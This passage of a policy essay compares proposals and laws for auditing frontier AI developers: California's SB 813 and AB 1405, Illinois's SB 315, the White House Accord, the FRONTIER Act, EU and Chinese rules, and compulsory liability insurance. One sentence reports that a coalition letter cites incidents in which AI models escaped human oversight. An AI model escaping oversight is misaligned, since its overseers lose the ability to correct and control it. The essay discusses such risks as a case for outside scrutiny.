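| Later 2025 draft | The Attorney General | The same | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
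| January 2026 | A new state commission | The same, and whether risks were acceptable | Nothing |
| Mid-2026 drafts | Criteria from a new state commission | Whether a system met, or substantially exceeded, minimum standards | Nothing at first; a later draft made a completed audit relevant evidence |
| Enacted law | The Government Operations Agency | The risks of a system, and how to measure them | A completed audit is relevant evidence |

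The affirmative defence would have covered any claim for personal injury or property damage. The presumption that replaced it was fairly weak, because any admissible evidence "the court finds contrary to the presumption" could overcome it. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0 in April 2025, when it still offered legal protection.

The full Senate never voted on the presumption, which had been removed before the bill came to a vote. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy records that the Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 on 27 January 2026. That vote is also poor evidence of support for the final law, because the Assembly later removed the commission and most of the verifiers' duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, although some commentary from July 2026 describes it as having failed.

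The drafts also departed from Ball and Fathom's theory, in which the government chooses the outcomes. Under the January 2026 text, each applicant would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, measurements and targets. The commission could have approved or rejected the whole plan, but not modified it. Applicants would therefore have made the first and most detailed decisions about how safe a system had to be. The power to reject a plan would have been a check on applicants only if the commission knew enough to recognise a weak target.

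### What the enacted law gives a developer

Earlier drafts of SB 813 required verifiers to certify systems that met their requirements and to decertify those that stopped meeting them. The enacted law contains neither duty and no longer provides for a certificate. It directs the Government Operations Agency to decide who qualifies as an IVO, and lets IVOs and their clients agree by contract on what the IVO will provide.

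A developer that has been audited gains one modest advantage in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant to the case but does not decide it. California courts generally admit relevant evidence already, so this probably does little more than prevent an argument over whether the jury should hear about the audit.

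Even that advantage is odd, because the clause refers to an audit without requiring that the system passed it or that the auditor was an IVO. The heating model's developer could mention the audit, but the flat's owner could ask why it missed the fault or cite any criticism the auditor had made.

It is also unclear which standards will count. Under the mid-2026 drafts, a commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for AI systems. The enacted law instead directs the agency to identify and consider existing standards when it sets the criteria for IVOs, and to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A court may have to decide whether a standard the agency merely considered counts as one it "identified".

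The law expressly allows developers to go without an IVO or an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. McNerney's office also called the framework voluntary when it announced the signing in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The main reward is therefore commercial. A hospital choosing between two similar products may trust the one whose verifier has state approval, though the agency must publish a statement that its criteria do not amount to an endorsement of any AI system. Nobody can earn this reward yet, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to finish the application rules and criteria.

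Applicants will have to show technical expertise, explain their proposed methods and stay free of their clients' control. The agency must also have procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for problems such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report once a year on its methods and relevant changes to its governance and funding.

### Rules for auditors who serve voluntary clients

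A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors, though developers can still decline an audit. The same agency has to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

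Registered auditors must pay an annual fee, give the agency information about themselves and display their registration number in advertisements. They must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. They cannot take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also cannot punish employees for whistleblowing. Members of the public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

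The final version is weaker than earlier drafts on one familiar conflict of interest. Those drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. According to CalMatters, the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the client later still has a reason to be lenient.

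Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, so that they do not have to follow two similar sets of rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the state's accountancy board, which must investigate. However, experience with financial accounts does not by itself qualify anyone to assess a frontier model.

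Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, wrote to the legislature in June to support the two bills as complementary parts of one framework. The bills do fit together, since an IVO is an auditor with an additional state designation. But the agency's criteria for IVOs are due a year before the registry, so the first IVOs could start work before AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors applies.

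### Smaller steps in Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut has chosen a pilot with up to five IVOs. A pilot suits a model promoted mainly as a way to experiment. If several IVOs assess comparable systems, the state could learn whether they reach similar conclusions, and it could change the rules before companies depend on them. But five verifiers would be too few to show how a large market behaves, especially whether developers drift towards the most lenient one.

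Virginia's HB 797 directs the legislature's technology commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible and what effect it would have, according to PolicyRisk. The IVOs would assess AI models and applications against best practices for preventing injury and property damage, much as in California's early drafts. The governor approved the bill on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), and it took effect on 1 July. The law gives developers no benefit for certification, since it only requires the commission to report its findings and recommendations.

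### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The federal government has tried to obtain outside checks without approving verifiers or offering legal protection. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which later coverage lists under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

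They agreed to set up four layers of control for frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it identifies.
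- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is close to how large companies organise financial oversight. It makes sense because an outside auditor can do little good if it reports only to the managers whose work it criticises.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

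The original document had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some with the White House's AI task force in early December. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

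The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they need standards to audit against. This could be useful if the auditors help expose gaps early. But an auditor that helps design the standards and then judges compliance with them would be checking its own work.

Desai, whose firm could benefit from stricter rules, points out that the Accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a qualified team and give it broad access, while another paid for a narrow review that left out its most serious risks, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality reviews and reports that state clearly what the assessor left out.

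California's laws will settle some of these questions by setting conditions on auditors' independence and expertise. A company could eventually satisfy the Accord by hiring a California-approved IVO, but the December deadline will pass long before the state has to decide who qualifies. The companies may settle the questions themselves. They have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and the task force may let the industry set up its own regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

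### Would legal protection make developers safer?

Weil objects that certification in exchange for legal protection rewards a developer only for the precautions that earn the certificate. Suppose the fault in the heating model would cause $5 million of damage across many flats, and repairing it before release would cost $2 million. If injured owners can prove negligence for half of that damage, the developer expects to pay $2.5 million in lawsuits if it leaves the fault alone, which is enough to justify the repair. But if a certificate is a complete defence and the IVO does not test for this fault, the developer expects to pay nothing, and the repair is a $2 million loss.

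Supporters of certification can reply that lawsuits are often less effective than this. If owners could prove negligence in only a third of the cases, the developer would expect to pay about $1.7 million and would not make the repair even without a certificate. An IVO that tested for the fault would then prevent damage that the courts would not. The disagreement is partly about whether a verifier with a list of tests or a developer worried about being sued is more likely to notice a new danger. The verifier may do better with failures that engineers already understand, but the developer often knows more than anyone else about unfamiliar ones, and a complete defence would remove one of its reasons to act on that knowledge.

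Verifiers can also have a reason to check for more than their lists require. Under the 2025 drafts of SB 813, the Attorney General could revoke a verifier's approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm. A verifier with many clients would have had a lot to lose from one bad certificate. The enacted law does not list such harm among the factors the agency must consider when suspending or removing a verifier.

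California's final compromise largely avoids Weil's objection, because developers keep almost all of their liability after completing an audit. This also gives them little legal reason to volunteer. Stronger protection would attract more developers but weaken their other incentives to take care. Ball's approach of protecting developers only from liability for misuse by customers is a possible middle course, although developers can often prevent misuse too, for example by making a model refuse dangerous requests.

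BSA, a trade association for business software companies, objects that state approval of verifiers is premature. The concern is reasonable, because researchers still disagree about how to test for some of the most serious risks, and official approval could make weak methods look more reliable than they are. It could also entrench the firms that win approval first. Supporters can reply that companies are already hiring auditors, including under the Accord, and that waiting for mature standards leaves buyers with no official help in choosing among auditors. SB 813 also requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and revise them as the technology changes. BSA's objection would have been stronger against the 2025 drafts, which would have let an unproven certificate defeat or weaken an injured person's claim.

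The Center for Democracy and Technology worries that certification may protect companies more than the public. Removing the legal shield deals with part of this problem, but a company can also use a favourable audit to reassure customers and discourage regulation. Outsiders need to see the findings to judge whether the reassurance is justified. The January 2026 draft would have required IVOs to give the legislature an annual report on their combined results, the repairs they had ordered and whether companies had made them. Under the enacted law, their annual reports cover methods, governance and funding. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the client, so a developer may be able to advertise an audit that the public has never read.

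## The case for verification required by law

Voluntary verification depends on somebody with bargaining power, such as a hospital or an agent's user, asking for it. But if a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, most of the people who fall ill will never have used the model or dealt with its developer. Many governments similarly require inspections of industrial boilers because an explosion can kill neighbours who never bought anything from the factory. Supporters of compulsory verification argue that only the law can require a check on behalf of these people.

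Requiring verification by law also removes the competitive advantage of refusing it. Suppose two developers plan to release rival models in March. An audit costs $20 million and delays a release by a month, and a company with a month's lead takes $200 million of business from the other. A developer that volunteers alone loses $220 million, so neither volunteers, even if both would prefer that every developer be audited. If the law requires both to have an audit, each pays $20 million and neither gains a lead. This works only for rivals the law covers. A developer that is based abroad and sells elsewhere can still skip the audit and release a month earlier.

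Customers, insurers and investors may persuade some developers to accept audits, but Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to take part, and that will probably require a legal duty at some point. Voluntary audits can come first, to show which methods work before a legislature makes them compulsory.

Voluntary audits are also hard to compare because one company can pay for a much narrower review than another. Desai warns of this problem with the White House Accord. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception. Labeling audits by level would help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. A law could go further and require every company's audit to meet the same level, or at least to cover the same questions.

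In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen made several of these points in a letter to the US Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group that signed the letter, published it. The coalition wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for compulsory, independent audits against standards set by the government. The letter cites recent incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight, which strengthen the case for outside scrutiny, although a yearly audit might not have caught them.

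Legislators can require developers to hire a private auditor, as Illinois has done, or they can have a public body test or approve models.

### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois's SB 315 passed with support from both parties, by 52 votes to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test exempts start-ups, but it also exempts a laboratory that spends billions on training and sells almost nothing, even if it uses a very capable model internally.

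Each covered developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan, the framework must cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2028 the developer must also hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the part of the law that governs these frameworks.

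The auditor needs relevant experience as well as financial independence from the developer. The developer can impose security and confidentiality rules on the auditor's access to its materials. According to DLA Piper, the auditor's report must:

- describe whether the developer complied;
- recommend ways to improve the policies and processes that ensure compliance;
- assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff in charge of the framework and given them enough authority.

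The law does not define "internal controls" any further, so early auditors will have some freedom to decide how deeply to look.

The main weakness is that the auditor judges each developer against a framework the developer wrote itself. Suppose developer A promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, have outsiders repeat the test, and withhold any model that scores above a stated threshold. Developer B promises to consider biological risks and run whatever tests its safety team thinks appropriate. If A skips one outside test, the auditor will record a failure. B can pass with much less work, although it is probably more dangerous.

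An auditor could still criticise B for leaving out a required subject, such as cybersecurity. But SB 315 does not require the auditor to judge whether B's tests are demanding enough or its limits low enough. The law may even encourage A to make vaguer promises, because precise ones are easier to break. An Illinois audit therefore covers bystanders and holdouts but does little to help anyone compare A with B, because a clean report would mean something different for each.

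Knowing whether companies keep their promises is still useful. Outsiders mostly cannot tell at present, and the coalition complains about this in its letter. A developer that knows an auditor will read its access records next year also has a reason to keep its promises now.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois's duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as the audit duty. Most covered developers should have a record by then, because California has required similar documents since January 2026. If Illinois had been the first state to require frameworks, the first auditors would have had almost nothing to examine.

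Critics of compulsory audits often object that AI auditing is not an established profession. Illinois requires auditors to have experience but does not license them, and the field has no settled methods. Supporters can reply that a legal duty creates the demand a profession needs to grow, and that developers and auditors have almost 18 months to prepare.

Financial auditing offers some support for both sides. The United States began requiring audited accounts from companies selling shares to the public in 1933, but accountants did not adopt general auditing standards until the late 1940s. In the years between, the auditors of the drug company McKesson & Robbins approved accounts that included about $19 million of assets that did not exist, partly because nobody physically checked the inventory. The legal requirement came before good methods, and the scandal helped to produce them. Opponents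 can reply that a missed flaw in a frontier model could cost much more than $19 million, and that accountancy was already a licensed profession in 1933.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies this large. Nobody yet knows what a frontier audit will cost, but even $5 million would be only 1 percent of revenue for a company at Illinois's revenue threshold. Costs would rise if several states required separate audits of the same company. Delay, staff time and the risk of leaks may matter more than the expense.

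### Regulatory markets

Illinois leaves open who should decide whether a framework is good enough. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government choose outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Ball and Fathom's scheme is similar, but Hadfield and Clark's would legally require every AI company to hire one of these regulators. Companies could choose which one to hire, which gives regulators an incentive to compete on leniency, so the scheme depends on the government noticing when a regulator does a bad job.

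Judging regulators by their results is easier for common accidents than for catastrophes. If thousands of self-driving cars operate under each regulator, officials can compare crash rates after a year. But suppose that a strict regulator and a lenient one each supervise five frontier developers. Each developer under the strict regulator has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and each developer under the lenient one has a 1 percent chance. After ten years, there is still about a 60 percent chance that none of the lenient regulator's developers has caused a catastrophe. Officials could not wait for results, so they would have to repeat some of the tests themselves or judge the methods in advance. Either would require much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to find outside government.

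### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted legislation for something close to a regulatory market. Their first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was a June 2026 discussion draft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would have licensed IVOs. Large developers would have had to hire an IVO to judge whether they followed their frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes this as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois audit.

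The successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates the two kinds of check and applies the more demanding one only to the biggest companies. All the schemes in this table use both the 10^26 computing threshold and the financial thresholds.

| | Illinois's SB 315 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
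| Financial threshold | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What the verifier judges | Compliance with the rules on frameworks | Compliance and adequacy | Compliance with the developer's framework | Adequacy, on top of the compliance audit |
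| Who may verify | An independent auditor with relevant experience | A federally licensed IVO | An independent auditor with relevant experience | A federally licensed IVO |
| How often | Yearly | Twice a year | Yearly | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators. A company just above the lower thresholds might have revenue of only about $17 million a year, so a $5 million audit would take 30 percent of it. But the same company would be spending about $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would add only 1.5 percent to that. The new thresholds also mean that fewer developers would face the more demanding check, an adequacy assessment. A developer with revenue of $600 million a year would have faced one under the June draft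 but would face at most a compliance audit under the FRONTIER Act.

For a very large developer, an assessment would work as follows:

1. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The assessment covers models that the company uses internally as well as those it releases.
2. The IVO sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a critical report or negotiate changes before the government sees it.
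3. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion.
5. If the IVO later decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has gained new abilities, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model.

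The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. The government would then not have to wait for a catastrophe to discover that an IVO with a spotless record was careless.

### What counts as adequate

Both federal texts define safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This goes beyond checking a company's promises, but it is a strange standard for protecting bystanders. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. A more profitable model could pass with a higher chance of disaster. The benefits may go mainly to the developer and its customers, while people who never agreed to the risk bear much of the damage.

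A regulator or court might interpret the standard more strictly. The Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, which would make results more comparable than in Illinois. But each IVO would still propose its own tests and measurements, and two IVOs could reasonably disagree about whether a 1 percent chance was really 0.1 or 5 percent.

The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, which is at least a good answer to the objection that fixed rules go out of date. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises this approach. An IVO would have to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and would lose its licence if they became obsolete.

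The computing and financial thresholds are less flexible, because the Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year, after two years a new company could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about a ninth of that amount. The law would not cover that company unless Congress amended it.

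The sponsors fixed two practical problems in the June draft. The draft would have required developers to hire an IVO within a year of the law's enactment, even if the government had not yet licensed any. Under the FRONTIER Act, that year starts when the first IVO with room for a client is licensed, which is a sensible response to the shortage of auditors. Under the June draft, an IVO could also have lost its licence when a client's safeguards failed, even if it had warned the client. The new text protects an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the client did not make.

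Both versions would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes at the companies they assess, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Immunity might attract firms that could not afford to be sued over a catastrophe, but it also means an IVO would lose much less from a bad judgment than an insurer would.

### State law and the prospects of the federal bills

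The June draft would have barred states from specifically regulating AI model development for three years, after which both the ban and the federal verification rules would have expired. Developers would have had a year to hire an IVO, so Congress might have displaced much of the Illinois law in return for about two years of federal checks. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the new bill would also override state safeguards. It also says whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations, although the bill would let the public report serious safety incidents confidentially.

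Supporters want one set of federal rules in place of what Representative Scott Peters calls a "fifty-state patchwork". Common rules would make audits easier to compare and save companies from paying for several. The coalition that wrote to the Senate instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. This would cost developers more, but a weak federal law would do less damage because states could still pass stricter ones.

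The bill has made little visible progress. Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September but none had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. For now, Illinois has the only US law that requires audits of frontier developers.

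### Public checks in the European Union

A public body does not need to win clients, so it has less reason than a private auditor to please the companies it examines. It can also use classified weapons information that most private auditors may not see. These are probably the best arguments for public testing, at least of the most dangerous capabilities.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines public powers with a lot of self-assessment. Who checks a system depends on what it does. Some products need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to examine products before they go on sale. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, by 16 months for sensitive uses and by a year for regulated products.

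| Type of AI | Who checks it | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The company that provides the system | From 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely | A notified body, unless the provider follows official technical standards and chooses to assess itself | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | Usually a notified body, if existing product law requires one | From 2 August 2028 |
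| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can evaluate the model | Since 2 August 2025 for new models; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

A medical device may therefore need an outside check before sale, while a frontier model does not. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

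The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand documents from these developers. If the documents are not enough to determine whether a developer has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Appointing outside experts partly makes up for the shortage of technical staff in government, but many of the people qualified to test a frontier model have worked for its developer or a competitor.

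The office's power works more like a tax inspection than a yearly audit, because a developer may never be evaluated but has to be ready. How much this deters carelessness depends on how often the office uses the power. A voluntary code of practice that supports the Act goes somewhat further, since developers that sign it agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in 2025.

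Europe's delay supports the objection that legislatures can require checks before anybody is ready to carry them out. The official technical standards were late, and companies would have had to prove compliance without them. But the delay also makes people applying for jobs and loans wait longer for protection.

### China's assessment before public release

China comes closer to requiring approval in advance. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most public chatbots. The company tests the service itself or hires someone to do so, then submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials can run their own tests before granting registration.

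A 2024 technical standard makes the assessment unusually concrete. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

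Fixed percentages make it easy to compare companies and hard for an official to invent a reason for rejection. But a company can meet them by training a model to pass familiar questions without making it safer in general. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, so they would miss some of the risks that the FRONTIER Act addresses.

The content of the test shows how a government can misuse a power of approval. The first group of risks in the Chinese standard covers violations of "core socialist values", including content that incites people to subvert state power. Officials can use the same procedure to keep either weapons instructions or criticism of the government out of a chatbot. Narrow legal criteria, written reasons and appeals to independent courts would reduce this danger elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act, for example, limits emergency orders to imminent catastrophic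 risks and requires the Secretary of Commerce to state the facts behind a final order.

Politicians can also fail to use such a power when they should. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September 2026 and signed the White House Accord later that month. An agency whose leaders answer to the president could become much stricter or more lenient within weeks. Licensed private verifiers would offer some protection against such swings, as long as officials could not revoke a licence simply because they disliked a finding.

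### Attempts in the US Senate

Several senators want the federal government to examine models itself. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in mid-September negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, while overriding state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by 29 September the talks between the parties had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

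On the same day, the Democratic senator Mark Warner tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made reviews of advanced AI mandatory. He asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators would support it.

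According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a separate Warner bill would require developers to give a frontier model's weights and technical details to the National Security Agency, an electronic intelligence and code-breaking agency, at least 21 days before release. The agency has cybersecurity expertise that few private auditors could match. But three weeks is a short time for the agency to study a new model and for the developer to fix any problems found. Copies of every leading model in one place would also be an attractive target for spies, and some citizens would object to an intelligence agency holding them.

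Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released another framework on 7 October that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If it succeeds, OpenAI could face compulsory outside checks before Congress has agreed on rules for other AI companies.

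## The case for compulsory insurance with privately chosen verifiers

The federal bills would make developers hire verifiers, and government officials would then have to judge whether those verifiers were any good. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would leave most of that judgment to insurers, which lose money when they get it wrong. In July 2026 he proposed that the state require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Each developer would choose its insurer, and the insurer would decide what to check and either do the testing itself or hire specialists.

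An annual policy would cover the developer's whole business. The insurer would set the premium from facts it can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys its models. The existing policy would cover ordinary updates, but the insurer would reassess the risk for a new frontier training run, a public release of a model's weights or an unexpected new capability. Insurers charge more when they are unsure of the risk, so a developer whose models are hard to evaluate would pay extra, which Weil likens to a tax on opacity.

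Developers would get no legal protection in return, and the proposal works only if they are liable. An insurer that expects its client to win in court has little to lose from the client's accidents. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability. Under negligence law, a developer that takes the standard precautions will usually win even if those precautions are inadequate. Weil therefore argues in an earlier essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, for strict liability, which already applies to activities such as blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers.

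### Shavell's argument

The economic case for compulsory coverage comes largely from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), he analysed firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a firm with assets of 100 might cause an accident that costs bystanders 1,000. The chance of an accident is 2 percent, and precautions costing 5 would reduce it to 1 percent. The precautions would reduce the expected harm to bystanders by 10 (1 percent of 1,000), so the firm should take them. But the firm can lose only 100, so they would reduce its own expected loss by only 1, and it doesn't take them.

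The firm also has no financial reason to buy insurance. Its expected loss without coverage is 2, while full coverage at a fair price would cost 20. Nine-tenths of that premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear. A firm that dislikes risk might buy coverage anyway, but coverage becomes less attractive the poorer the firm is relative to the harm.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines laws that require a firm's assets and insurance together to reach a set amount. If the insurer can observe the firm's precautions, it will charge less when the firm takes them. If precautions cost 5 and then save the firm 1 percent of the required amount, they are worth taking only when that amount exceeds 500.

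| Required assets plus coverage | What precautions save the firm if the insurer can observe them | What they save if the insurer cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.82 |

The firm takes precautions only if the requirement is 1,000 and the insurer can observe whether it takes them. If the insurer can't, the premium is the same whatever the firm does, and paying it leaves the firm with less to lose. To meet the requirement, the firm pays a premium of about 18, which leaves it with 82. Precautions then save it 0.82, even less than without insurance.

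Compulsory coverage can still stop a firm from taking on a bad project. If the project would earn 10, an uninsured firm goes ahead because its expected loss is only 2. If the firm must carry coverage of 1,000, its expected cost rises to 20 without precautions, or 15 with precautions that the insurer rewards. Both figures exceed 10, so the firm drops the project.

The argument is strongest for harm to bystanders. Shavell notes that when the potential victims are a firm's own customers, compulsory coverage tends to do more harm than good. Customers who know about a risk will pay less for the product, which already gives the firm a reason to reduce the risk.

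The example also shows a problem with Weil's argument that the government would not need AI expertise because it would only set the minimum coverage and supervise insurers' finances and conduct. A minimum set too low can defeat the purpose, as the requirement of 400 does here. In an earlier essay, Weil accepts that regulators would have to estimate the maximum harm a system is likely to cause, which would probably take advances in the science of testing models. In a talk summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil favoured requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, which would require somebody in government to know what those capabilities are.

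### Insuring companies that are already rich

Frontier developers are much richer than the firm in Shavell's model. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that even companies with several very large policies have no more than $20 billion of coverage. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay a $20 billion judgment themselves. Trout thought such a judgment might bankrupt some start-ups, possibly including Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, but investors have since valued Anthropic at several times that. The largest developers are therefore probably judgment-proof only for catastrophes that would also exceed any available insurance policy.

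Under the rule Shavell studied, a developer with $100 billion in assets could meet a $2 billion requirement without buying insurance, and would then go unchecked. If the purpose is to give every developer a verifier, the law has to require an outside insurer. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

Lawmakers would also have to decide at what point the insurer starts paying. If coverage starts after a small deductible, the insurer has a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but the developer has less of one. According to Trout, Weil would prefer coverage that starts only after the developer has exhausted its own assets. That keeps the developer fully exposed, but if the developer had $100 billion, its insurer would lose nothing in a $50 billion disaster and would have little reason to look for the faults that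 might cause one. Sharing each loss would be a reasonable compromise. If the developer paid 20 percent of every claim up to the policy's limit, both it and the insurer would lose money in small accidents as well as large ones.

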